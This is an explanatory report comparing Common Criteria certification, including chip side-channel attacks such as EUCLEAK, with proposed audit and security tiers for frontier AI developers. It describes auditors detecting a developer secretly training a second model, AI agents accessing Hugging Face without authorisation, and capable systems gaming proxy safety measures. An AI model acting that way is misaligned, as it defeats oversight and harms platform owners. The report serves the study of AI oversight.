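For example, suppose N = 23, h = 4, r = 9 and s = 18, and the attacker learns that k = 5. Then 18 × 5 − 4 = 86, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 23. The key multiplied by 9 must leave the same remainder, so the key is 7, because 9 × 7 = 63 = 2 × 23 + 17. In practice the numbers have about 256 binary digits, but the attacker needs only a few digits of k from each of several signatures.

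In TPM-Fail, researchers got that information by measuring how long signatures took. One affected product was an STMicroelectronics TPM that the French scheme had certified in 2018. In Minerva, researchers found the same type of leak in several products, including Athena IDProtect, a smart card with a French certificate from 2012.

Patel lists both flaws among those found in products "certified at high assurance levels" but does not give the levels. The Athena card was probably certified at EAL4+ or higher, like nearly every certified smart card. The STMicroelectronics chip was probably certified at about the same level as Infineon's TPMs.

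Nobody has published a reason why the French laboratory missed the leak in the TPM, and its technical report is confidential. For the Athena card, the discoverers traced a likely cause through public documents. Janovsky and colleagues explain that the card's chip came with a separately certified encryption library, which offered a secure set of functions and a fast set. Only the secure set had protection against attacks that measure a chip's power use. The card's programmers seem to have used the fast functions by mistake.

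Composite evaluation should catch this kind of mistake, since the card laboratory is responsible for checking such precautions. If the discoverers are right, each certified part worked as its own documents described, but the card's maker combined them incorrectly. The reference graph in sec-certs shows 32 other certificates that cite affected versions of the library, although the cards they cover may have used the secure functions.

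### EUCLEAK

In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) broke ECDSA on Infineon's chips, including the one in the YubiKey 5, a small device for logging in to online accounts. The weakness was that dividing by the secret number k took a varying amount of time. With a probe held near the chip, Roche could follow this step through its electromagnetic signals and work out the private key.

Germany's scheme had certified the YubiKey's chip and its encryption library at EAL6+. Roche worked out the attack using a Feitian smart card with a similar Infineon chip, certified at EAL5+. The flaw had existed for about 14 years, during which the affected chips and library went through about 80 evaluations with vulnerability analysis at grade 4 or 5.

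Many of those 80 evaluations were repeat certifications of the same design, which can rely on earlier results, so there were fewer than 80 independent chances to find the flaw. One chip family had seven certificates between 2015 and 2024.

The flaw was easy to overlook. Roche first spent a long time on the main calculation in the signature and found nothing. The division used a standard method that, as far as Roche knew, nobody had attacked in this way before. Infineon had also disguised k with a random mask, which the attack had to get around, and evaluators may have thought that the mask was enough.

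The laboratories might even have been right to pass the chip under their own rules. The whole project took two years, and on the general points scale a flaw that takes an expert more than six months of work to find and exploit does not fail a product at any level.

This is only a rough guide, since smart-card evaluators use a stricter scale. An attacker could also need less than two years, and evaluators can examine design documents that Roche did not have. Somebody reading the code with this question in mind would probably have noticed that the time taken by the division varied.

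The attack is far harder to use than ROCA. To copy a YubiKey, an attacker has to take it for a few minutes, open the case, and return it unnoticed. The equipment costs about €10,000, and for many accounts the attacker also needs the password. Roche still recommends using a YubiKey over having no such device.

Roche told Infineon about the vulnerability in April 2024, and by July the company had a tested patch. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that Germany's certification body, BSI, then issued new certificates for three Infineon TPMs with corrected software. BSI said Germany's identity card was not vulnerable, but it was still analysing other products built on Infineon chips.

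### Assumptions that exclude real use

The chip attacks exposed flaws in parts that evaluators had examined. Ordinary products can also pass because the evaluation leaves out the conditions in which people use them.

Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, criticised the EAL4 certification of a version of Windows. As Janovsky and colleagues summarise his argument, the evaluation assumed a well-managed group of users who were not hostile. A buyer could therefore learn little from the level about how secure Windows would be on a network that strangers could reach. A higher level with the same assumptions would not have helped much, since evaluators take assumptions as true at every level.

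A Norwegian certificate for a network camera is a more extreme case. The certification report states that attackers "have no chance to connect any malicious devices into the local network". The evaluators probably never tested the network interface, where an attacker would most likely start.

Vendors can also rely on the boundary of the evaluation after certification. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 maintenance reports for products with vulnerabilities found after certification. Several vendors argued that the flaw was outside the target of evaluation, and gave their reasons in analyses that are not public. One vendor left the vulnerable feature in place and updated the manual to ensure it stayed switched off. Another took three years to fix three flaws that had been public before the product was first certified.

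In 2007 Route Fifty reported Shapiro's broader objection that even at the high levels, evaluators check that the code matches the specification but do not review it for bugs, so a buyer can trust the specification but not the implementation. He judged EAL1 to EAL5 "not good enough for commercial or military use" and EAL6 and EAL7 promising but too little explored. His criticism is too harsh on the levels above EAL4, where the laboratory must also search methodically for exploitable weaknesses. But ROCA and EUCLEAK were both implementation flaws in products at EAL5 or above.

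The same article wrongly claims that evaluation at EAL1 to EAL4 covers only documents and the development process. Evaluators test the product itself at every level, and at EAL4 they also read part of its source code.

### Who chooses and pays the laboratory

The vendor chooses the laboratory, negotiates the fee and can use a different laboratory next time. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, criticised this arrangement in papers with several co-authors, which Patel summarises. Anderson and Fuloria argued in 2009 that certification has the same problem as the used-car market. Buyers cannot tell a thorough evaluation from a lenient one, so they will not pay more for a thoroughly evaluated product. Vendors then have a reason to pick the laboratory that gives them the least trouble.

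In 2012, Murdoch, Bond and Anderson described how they had defeated a certified PIN-entry device, the terminal on which a shopper types a card's PIN. They cut a small hole in the case and hooked a paperclip onto an internal line, which an attacker with almost no money could have done. The certification report was withheld from the people who relied on the device.

Shapiro told Route Fifty that people had already seen vendors move to a second evaluator when the first would not give them what they wanted. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, claimed that some foreign laboratories were making a fortune because they were easier than American ones. Neither gave data to support his claim.

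Janovsky and colleagues agree that paying laboratories this way creates a conflict of interest. They add that the conflict was one reason the American standards agency NIST was moving away from independent test laboratories in its programme for cryptographic modules.

Laboratories have an incentive to be lenient because vendors pay them, but how much this affects results is unclear. A national certification body reviews each evaluation, and a laboratory that passes bad products risks its accreditation. Leniency would be easiest to hide in vulnerability analysis, where the depth of the work depends on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time. It could explain why evaluators missed the paperclip attack. It explains EUCLEAK less convincingly, because an expert with no such incentive still needed two years.

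### Secret reports

Outsiders cannot check most of these explanations, because laboratories' technical reports are confidential. The reports describe unpublished designs and could help attackers, so vendors have legitimate reasons to keep them secret. But a reader of a certificate cannot tell how long the evaluators spent on an attack, and another laboratory cannot repeat the work.

Shapiro wanted the full trail of evidence to be public, including source code, and admitted that this would suit open-source software much better than proprietary products. Janovsky and colleagues propose more modest changes. Certification bodies would publish the analysis behind each maintenance decision, list every vulnerability the vendor considered, and give a reason whenever a certificate ends early. Laboratories would automate some tests with openly available tools so that others could rerun them.

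The researchers who discovered Minerva, and those who broke an NXP chip in Google's Titan security key in 2021, used public certification reports to work out which other products were at risk. The Titan search took between half a day and a day. Janovsky and colleagues repeated it with their database in 15 minutes and found 15 more certificates that cite the vulnerable library.

### Nine ways an evaluation goes wrong

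Patel sorts failures in the laboratory's work into nine classes. The descriptions below condense Patel's, and the last column reflects the costs Patel attributes to each class.

| Class | What goes wrong | Who mainly pays |
|---|---|---|
| E1 Scope | The boundary is too wide, too narrow, or emptied by assumptions | Vendor and buyer |
| E2 Profile conformance | The product lacks something its Protection Profile requires | Vendor |
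| E3 Requirement coverage | The product behaves differently from its Security Target | Vendor |
| E4 Evidence | Documents or test records do not support the verdict | Vendor and laboratory |
| E5 Cryptography | The vendor cannot document components it bought from others | Vendor |
| E6 Test coverage | Evaluators test most thoroughly what is easiest to test | Buyer |
| E7 Vulnerability analysis | Buyers mistake a limited search for an all-out attack | Buyer |
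| E8 Guidance | Administrators cannot reach or keep the evaluated configuration | Buyer |
| E9 Drift | The product and its settings change after certification | Buyer |

Problems in classes E2 to E5 mostly cause delay, because the evaluation catches them and the vendor has to fix them or change its claims. Problems in classes E1 and E6 to E9 leave a buyer with less security than expected.

A Common Criteria certificate records the same pass for tests that evaluators ran in different ways. A network device, for example, often has to both accept encrypted connections as a server and start them as a client. Evaluators can test the server side with their own tools, but on the client side they depend on whatever commands the device offers. Patel sometimes had to copy test tools onto the device and run them there. Some requirements concern failures, such as a broken source of random numbers, that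 evaluators can trigger only in a special build from the vendor.

The benefits of a laboratory evaluation can be lost once the product is in use. Some settings disappear when the device restarts, and unless the manual says how to save them, the administrator leaves the evaluated configuration without knowing it. The instructions for that configuration are often in a separate supplement that most administrators never see.

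Higher levels address only some of these problems. They require more testing and stronger attacks on the product, which helps with E6 and E7. The requirements for user guidance are the same at all seven levels, so higher levels don't address E8. Drift gets worse because each change to the product affects more evidence. Higher levels may also make narrow boundaries more common, since everything inside the boundary takes more work to document. The products that reached EAL7 had very small boundaries.

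Patel thinks vendors could prevent seven of the nine failures with better preparation. The other two, E7 and E9, come from the evaluation model itself, because laboratories have limited time to search for flaws and certify one version at one moment. Patel does not claim to know how often each failure happens, and has the least first-hand experience of vulnerability analysis.

### What evaluation does find

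Evaluators do find flaws, although critics mostly discuss the ones they missed. American officials told GAO in 2006 that laboratories found software flaws in nearly all evaluated products, and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. All four vendors that GAO asked said evaluators had found problems in their products or documents. Six of the seven vendors GAO visited said evaluation had improved how they developed software, which could also benefit products that never went to a laboratory.

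If the average is right, the 127 products that the American scheme had validated by then had about 250 to 380 fixes in total. Attackers could have used some of the flaws behind those fixes. However, vendors could also pass by removing a flawed function from the evaluation while still shipping it with the product.

The average was presumably the officials' impression, because the scheme kept no such figures. GAO concluded that nobody had measured whether the process worked. Almost all of those products were at EAL4 or below, so the average also cannot show whether a higher level finds more.

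The chip attacks also offer some evidence in favour of evaluation. Roche could not break the main part of the signature calculation and needed two years to find a way around it. Many unevaluated products would probably take much less time to break, although Infineon has its own reasons to build strong chips and might have done so without a certificate.

Even a useful evaluation may not be the best use of the money. Paller told Route Fifty that evaluation would be acceptable if it cost $10,000 and took a few weeks, but that a vendor who would have to pay millions should spend the money improving the product instead. Shapiro thought evaluation was no worse than other kinds of inspection, but not cost-effective. Neither had measurements of an alternative to compare it with.

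GAO recommended that the American scheme consider publishing summary counts of findings, flaws and fixes, which would not reveal any one vendor's secrets. If laboratories broke those counts down by level and type of product, buyers could see whether an EAL5 evaluation finds flaws that an EAL4 evaluation misses. Finding out which flaws remain after certification would require giving the same team of attackers equal time with similar products at different levels.

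## Whether AI developers would seek a top tier and could afford it

Vendors sought high Common Criteria levels mainly when a buyer insisted on one, and they succeeded when the evaluated part was small and seldom changed. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, are in a different position. They are few and have very large revenues, and a failure could badly harm people who never bought the product. But they also compete on speed, and their products change far more often than a chip does.

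Two proposals already set out graded scales for AI developers. One grades how thoroughly an auditor examines a company, and the other grades how strong an attacker the company's security should withstand. An EAL combines both measures.

### The AI Assurance Levels

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain, and their dates for the top two levels assume that significant investment starts soon.

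| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | Ready (estimate of January 2026) | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One AI system from the outside, plus a few internal documents | Now | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the inner workings of key systems, safety documents, staff interviews | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
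| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, records and decisions | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus the computing hardware | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

The auditor relies less on the company's word at each higher level. At AAL-1 the auditor mostly accepts what the company says about itself. At AAL-2 the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests, which can expose sloppiness or selective reporting, but still assumes the company is not trying to deceive anyone. An AAL-3 auditor should catch most concealment.

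AAL-4 is for a company that might cheat with great skill, for example by training a second model in secret while auditors examine the first. To detect such cheating, auditors would rely on tamper-evident logs from the hardware, take sample chips apart to look for modifications, inspect sites without notice, and offer bounties to whistleblowers. Several independently chosen teams would do the work. Brundage and colleagues took this idea from arms control, and suggest that the United States and China might need such audits to check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI safety.

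The Common Criteria has nothing comparable, because even at EAL7 the laboratory examines only the product that the vendor submits. An auditor could also conclude at a high AAL that a company's safeguards are poor, whereas a Common Criteria certificate is issued only if the product passes.

Brundage and colleagues draw lessons from food safety, consumer products, safety-critical engineering, aviation, penetration testing and financial auditing. They do not include the Common Criteria, although its history is probably the closest precedent for a scale whose top level hardly anyone used. However, they suggest using a technology familiar from the Common Criteria, the data diode, which could let a data centre send auditors a small, agreed stream of monitoring data while preventing anyone from sending commands back in. AAL-4 audits might create some demand for diodes certified at EAL7.

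The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. It describes AAL-3 as at least very difficult today and AAL-4 as infeasible, and recommends only that the leading developers pilot them. No developer appears to have committed to AAL-3 or AAL-4.

The institute behind the proposal is also small. The Decoder reported that AVERI, where Brundage works, had raised $7.5 million and was aiming for $13 million to cover 14 staff. Some of its donors were employees of leading AI companies.

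### RAND's security levels

The research organisation RAND set out five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), after interviewing 32 experts. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

*Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes SL1 as protection against amateur attackers. SL2 requires a company to apply ordinary good practice everywhere, but does not cover insiders. The upper three levels are meant to protect against more dangerous attackers.

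| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Two |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Four |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the few most capable states | Eight |

At SL5, the company keeps its weights, except those in production use, on a completely isolated network. It obtains formal verification of key hardware and protects the weights as a government protects top-secret material. Security takes priority over keeping the service running, so if an isolated system fails, engineers may not plug in an outside device to find the fault. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

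RAND's levels resemble the Common Criteria's grades of vulnerability analysis more than its EALs, because the levels and the grades both describe an attacker. But RAND offers its levels as a rough planning tool, with no laboratory evaluation or certificate, so a company can claim a level on its own judgment.

Experts agreed much less about the top of this scale than the bottom. Some told RAND that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They disagreed most about measures that would slow down research, such as allowing a few dozen people at most to access the weights. Developers could use this disagreement as a credible excuse for not paying for a top level.

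A nonprofit group, the SL5 Task Force, is trying to make the top level achievable. Its first draft, by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, assumes an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The draft includes:

- a network for developing and running models that has no connection to the outside world
- "enclaves" for the weights, with physical limits on how fast data can leave
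- buildings based on the standards for American intelligence facilities, with shielding against electronic eavesdropping
- two authorised people present for the most sensitive work.

Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. The limits on data transfer might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, because encrypted physical media would be the only permitted way to move large amounts of data between enclaves. The security features of current AI chips also fall short of the draft's requirements.

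The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to do so. Developers have to start early because, according to the draft, they can't retrofit these capabilities at short notice. The Common Criteria similarly describes EAL4 as the highest level at which retrofitting an existing product line is likely to be economically feasible.

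The draft thanks security executives at Anthropic and OpenAI for their contributions, but says that being listed does not imply endorsement. Their involvement shows that the companies take SL5 seriously enough to help design it, but not that they have committed to reaching it. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adds five more levels for protecting the methods behind AI models, which can leak in a short conversation.

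### What laws and the White House accord ask for

Several measures could make developers buy audits, but they do little to specify how deep an audit must go. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. That would give auditors steady work, but an annual schedule alone gives a developer no reason to choose a deeper audit.

Two California bills mainly address who audits AI. SB 813 proposed that state-approved private organisations verify developers' safety measures, and AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors. Rules like these could make audits more trustworthy without making them more thorough.

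The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them against adversaries and secure them adequately, but it has no scale of assurance for this work. The Act's link to the Common Criteria is in its rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring. A certificate under an EU cybersecurity scheme can count as evidence that such a system meets the Act's cybersecurity requirements, if the EU has listed the scheme for this purpose. This gives vendors a reason to get certified, but not at the top level.

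The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is newer and covers the main American developers. Six companies signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing independently
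- a committee of independent board members who oversee the results.

Mondaq notes that the accord is not legally binding, carries no penalties, sets no technical standard for the auditor's tests and creates no government certification. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says that a federal task force is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days of early October. The law firm also notes that in June the president ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. The accord seemed to the firm to be a step in the opposite direction.

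According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies and the administration agreed on 3 December that each company would hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. The companies also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have a board committee review compliance by then.

The accord specifies no assurance level, and neither did NSTISSP No. 11, the American purchasing rule of 2002. The auditor checks whether a company's controls work as the company intended, much as a Common Criteria laboratory checks a product against the vendor's own Security Target. A company could reasonably say it has complied after hiring a team for a three-week review or after opening everything to auditors for three years.

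### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised more than the accord requires. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company and give them the same access as employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started to receive such access. Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* gives the terms. Six METR staff have desks, company equipment and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged exchanges or, as a rule, the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto the publication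 of METR's findings and may redact passages only in narrow categories that the two agreed on beforehand. METR may publicly object if it finds the cuts excessive.

METR's access goes beyond AAL-2 in some ways. Brundage and colleagues list embedded auditors as one way to achieve the continuous monitoring that AAL-3 calls for. But AAL-3 also requires full access to every model, several accredited auditors, an oversight body that receives unredacted reports, and payment from someone other than the company. No such oversight body exists, and the arrangement excludes model architecture, which would by itself keep it below AAL-3.

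OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. If Mowshowitz is right, the accord let OpenAI cite a weaker commitment than Altman's, which is a common danger with minimum standards.

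The negotiations over these agreements show how much the companies worry about secrecy. Before Anthropic announced its terms with METR, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing unnamed sources, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it has already worked with control their own methods and conclusions. It reserves the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it seeks only to have confidential information redacted, not to approve full reports.

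Deep audits also depend on employees who are willing to talk, and at AAL-3 auditors would have to be able to interview anyone relevant. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

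### Why developers might want a top tier

A few buyers and a lot of money supported high assurance for smart cards. Frontier AI also has a lot of money, and it has so few developers that one government, a few insurers or a group of large customers could influence most of the market. An agency that insisted on AAL-3 would have to persuade only a few developers, whereas the firewall market has hundreds of vendors.

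The potential harm is also greater. In July 2026 many AI agents accessed the platform of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without authorisation. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) connects this and similar incidents to an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. A bank that loses money to cloned cards has a financial reason to require better chips. Someone harmed by an AI system may have no contract with its developer, but lawsuits and regulators can pass some of the cost back to the developer.

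Developers also have their own reasons to want strong security. Thiergart and colleagues expect SL5 to be useful mainly to a company whose AI systems are close to doing AI research by themselves. Such a company would earn more and more from using its models internally, and a rival state would have a strong motive to steal them. The company would be buying security for itself, which no firewall or operating system vendor did when it sought EAL7.

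Reputation could also help, as it seems to have done for the EAL7 vendors. Anthropic and OpenAI made their pledges voluntarily, the second within days of the first. Reuters describes companies that are seeking trillion-dollar valuations and may soon go public. Their investors might value an independent opinion on risks that could ruin the company.

### Why they might not

Digital Equipment found with its kernel that general enthusiasm for safety is a poor substitute for a buyer who insists on it. No buyer now refuses an AI model because its developer lacks an AAL-3 audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audits into their purchasing rules, with stronger requirements for health and defence. This is the closest equivalent to the smart-card profiles, but it is still a recommendation.

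They also see limits to market pressure, because some developers don't sell to businesses or don't release products at all, and some may gain in the short term by cutting corners. A top tier that takes extra time puts any company that adopts it alone at a disadvantage. President Trump has praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", and CNBC describes him as unwilling to impede the industry's growth.

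Opponents could add that a compulsory top tier would protect the companies that can already afford it. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that create an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts. A graded scale would partly address this concern, because a government could require the top tier only of developers whose models pass some threshold of capability. But companies would argue about the threshold, which is as hard to define as the standard's "extremely high-risk situations".

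Under present rules, developers will therefore most likely cluster around AAL-1 and AAL-2, with one or two companies somewhat higher. The pledges of September 2026 are the best evidence against this forecast, because they moved two developers further in three months than any law had. A serious incident could move others. But a company can reduce access it granted voluntarily, unlike a vendor that must meet AVA_VAN.5 to sell to a passport office.

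### The fee and the developers' revenue

The largest AI developers could afford the fees. The estimate for AAL-1 is about what a vendor paid for an EAL4 evaluation twenty years ago. The estimate for the top levels is "several million dollars" a year, which might mean $5 million. A Reuters report of August 2026, *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, put the company's annualised revenue at over $65 billion by the end of July, citing one source. An Axios report of September, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, also relied on unnamed sources. At $65 billion a year, a company takes in $5 million in about 40 minutes, and the fees would still be affordable if both revenue figures were too high by half.

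The auditor's fee is only part of the cost. The Caernarvon partners spent about $13 on other work for every dollar spent on evaluation. If the same ratio applied here, a $5 million audit would require $65 million of other work, for a total of $70 million, or about 0.1% of revenue. The ratio comes from one unfinished project of a very different kind, so this is only a rough estimate. The cost would have to be ten times as high to reach 1% of revenue.

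SL5 would cost far more than an audit because it involves new buildings, special hardware and a slower way of working. Neither RAND nor the SL5 Task Force gives a total cost, and lost productivity is the hardest part to price.

Delay costs more than the audit fee. Suppose a new model would add 10% to the revenue of a company that earns $65 billion a year. Each month the company held it back for an audit would cost about $540 million in sales, over a hundred times the $5 million fee. The company might also lose customers to a rival that released first.

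The fee does matter for a small developer. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would take 5% of a start-up's $20 million revenue. Brundage and colleagues suggest that automation could lower costs over time, though they expect auditors to spend some of the savings on more computing power for their tests.

Developers also can't quickly get qualified auditors by spending more. In 2006 the American Common Criteria scheme needed 12 to 24 months to train a replacement reviewer, and AI evaluation is a younger field. Reuters reports that the companies discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If each of the six signatories wanted its own team of six under that rule, they would need 36 people with rare skills. CNBC describes most of the existing evaluators as small nonprofits that are still getting established, and says nobody has settled who should pay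 them. Laboratories that depend on their vendors' fees have a similar problem.

### A two-year evaluation and a seven-week lead

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the world's leading model keeps its lead for a median of about seven weeks. A Common Criteria evaluation can take one to two years even at EAL4.

If every lead lasted seven weeks, a one-year evaluation that began the day a model took the lead would finish seven models later, and a two-year evaluation fifteen models later. Each company's own models would be replaced more slowly, since the lead passes between several companies. If four developers took turns, each would produce a new leading model about every 28 weeks. A certificate would then arrive nearly two of the company's own generations late after a one-year evaluation, and nearly four after a two-year one. Either way, most customers would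 have stopped using the certified model by then.

Current reviews are much lighter than a top-tier audit, yet some still take longer than seven weeks. In February 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, including Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed one section from outside the company, on whether the model could cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. That review is dated 8 May, at least nine weeks after the report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with a shorter assessment window, covering AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. A four-week assessment fits within a seven-week lead, but evaluators can't do much more than AAL-1 or a light AAL-2 in that time.

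Companies could let auditors start before a model is released. METR's pilot included each company's most capable internal model at the time, which could be more capable than anything on sale. An evaluation that began during training might be well advanced by the release date, but a full year's evaluation would still delay the finished model, probably by months, while competitors released theirs. AI-written proofs might shorten some of the work, though somebody would still have to test each model.

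The delay would put a developer at much less of a competitive disadvantage if all the leading developers accepted it together. CNBC notes that Amodei has called for slower development of advanced models, and the signatories of the accord have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. A joint delay would need every serious competitor to take part, including those outside the United States, and some way to catch cheating. Brundage and colleagues designed AAL-4 for that task, but it doesn't exist yet.

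A more practical option is to examine what changes slowly. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors assess a company's governance and security once or twice a year, review each major release when it happens, and monitor the settings of running systems automatically. Smart-card makers similarly certify a chip once and build many cards on it. An auditor who already knows how a developer trains, tests and guards its models has less to learn about its next model.

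Security is the easiest part to treat this way because a building, a vetted workforce and an isolated network can outlast many generations of models. An evaluation of them could stay useful for years, so a top security level suits the industry's pace better than a top grade for each model would. But a company that waits for a theft or a new law before it starts building would need years to reach SL5, and the weights it meant to protect might be stolen by then.

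## What a top tier could certify in a frontier AI system

The vendor must define the Target of Evaluation (TOE) before a laboratory can start an evaluation. A frontier AI system has three plausible TOEs: the model's behaviour, the developer's safety argument and the process behind it, or the equipment that stores and confines the model. Only the equipment resembles the products that have reached EAL7.

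### AI products under the Common Criteria

Suppose a company sells a chatbot to government ministries. In its Security Target, the company could claim that users must log in, that one ministry cannot read another's conversations, and that the server keeps an audit log. A laboratory would test these functions as it would on any server. The company would then hold a certificate for an AI product whose answers nobody had evaluated.

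Claims about the system's answers are much harder to evaluate. Patel explains that requirements in a Protection Profile work as lists, such as permitted cipher suites or key sizes, which evaluators check one entry at a time. A machine-learning component learns its behaviour from examples, so nobody can list that behaviour. People usually discover its failures afterwards, for instance when an attacker fools it by slightly altering an input. Any change to its weights also creates a new version.

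A firewall might use a trained classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, to detect malicious files. No classifier will meet a requirement to block every malicious file. If the requirement is to block 99% of them, somebody has to decide which files count, and real attackers will send files that are not in the test set. Patel finds it unclear what a functional requirement for a classifier should specify, or how an evaluator would test one.

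Research on what a top tier could certify in a frontier AI system is at an early stage. Patel cites a study by Lopez-Flores and Muñoz on how to keep certification evidence current as a learning system changes, but what the vendor should claim about the system is still an open problem.

Patel raises two possibilities for certifying software that changes constantly. Evaluators could certify the process that produces each version and examine occasional samples, or certify a small, stable core and let everything around it change. Either would make a certificate mean less than it does now, and no scheme has a workable version of either. In an AI company, the process would be the developer's safety work, and the core would be the equipment around the model.

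### Why "does no catastrophic harm" has no formal statement

An EAL7 vendor starts by writing its security policy in mathematical logic. A data diode's policy covers one device with two ports, but an AI model can cause harm far from the developer's computers, after somebody has acted on its output.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes requirements on a system's outputs from requirements on the outcomes. Its example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world. The same advice about a drug dose, for instance, can be safe for an adult and fatal for a child. The developer would therefore need a very detailed model of the world even to state the requirement.

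They consider several ways around the problem, and each has a serious weakness:

- The developer could require that the model never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. Somebody would then need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.
- The developer could use a proxy that is easier to measure. A proxy that tracks harm well in normal situations can stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it. (Economists call this Goodhart's law.)
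- The developer could train a second model on human judgments of what is acceptable. Even unlimited data usually fits more than one set of preferences, and people typically can't interpret the trained model.
- The developer could demand something stricter than safety, for example that the system has no incentive to influence the outside world. A useful assistant would have trouble meeting that.

Researchers have proposed formal definitions of harm and causation, but "harm" is vague, and people disagree about edge cases. They also disagree about what makes a harm "catastrophic", including how many deaths it must cause, over what period, and how much the model must have contributed.

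Dalrymple and colleagues want society to settle these questions, ideally through collective deliberation. Under the Common Criteria the vendor chooses which claims to make, unless a buyer insists on a profile. An AI developer with the same freedom could offer a sound but nearly worthless proof that its model never writes more than 10,000 words in one answer.

Formal specification is easier when the whole system has a narrow job, as a self-driving car does and a general-purpose model does not. Nobody can formally specify what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly in a camera image, but engineers can specify that the car must not collide with one.

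### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues call their approach "guaranteed safe AI". They grade the options for each of its three components by how much safety each option would give if it worked. The last column of this table compares the components with what an EAL7 vendor supplies.

| Component | What it does | Lowest grade | Highest grade | Nearest counterpart at EAL7 |
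|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Predicts what would happen after each output | Assumptions hidden in the training data | None needed, because the specification covers every possible world | Assumptions about the operational environment |
| Safety specification | Defines which effects are acceptable | None | A statement of everything people might want, in all contexts | Formal security policy model |
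| Verifier | Guarantees that the system meets the specification, given the world model | No quantitative guarantee | A proof short enough for people to read and check | Formal proofs |

On the verifier scale of 0 to 10, levels 1 to 5 are kinds of testing, ranging from ad hoc tests to automated tools that monitor the model's internal state while searching for inputs that cause failures. Strong guarantees require level 8 or above. At level 8, the developer knows how much of the system's possible behaviour the tests have covered, and at level 9 it has a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure.

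Level 8 would be hard to reach for a chatbot. If a prompt consists of 1,000 tokens (word pieces) from a vocabulary of 100,000, the number of possible prompts is a 1 followed by 5,000 zeros. Any feasible number of tests covers practically none of them, so a useful guarantee would have to come from some understanding of how the model responds to similar prompts.

Engineers already build adequate world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars. For systems that deal with the public or the economy, Dalrymple and colleagues expect that AI would have to learn the model or write it as a program, with human experts auditing the result. They would allow a system to combine rigorous models of its own sensors with looser models of the people around it.

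The model can stay a black box if the verifier checks its output. One example is a language model that translates a program from C to Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors. The specification is that both programs do the same thing and that the new one lacks certain classes of vulnerability. A checker can reject translations that don't meet it, so nobody has to trust the model. Researchers have done this for some simple kinds of program.

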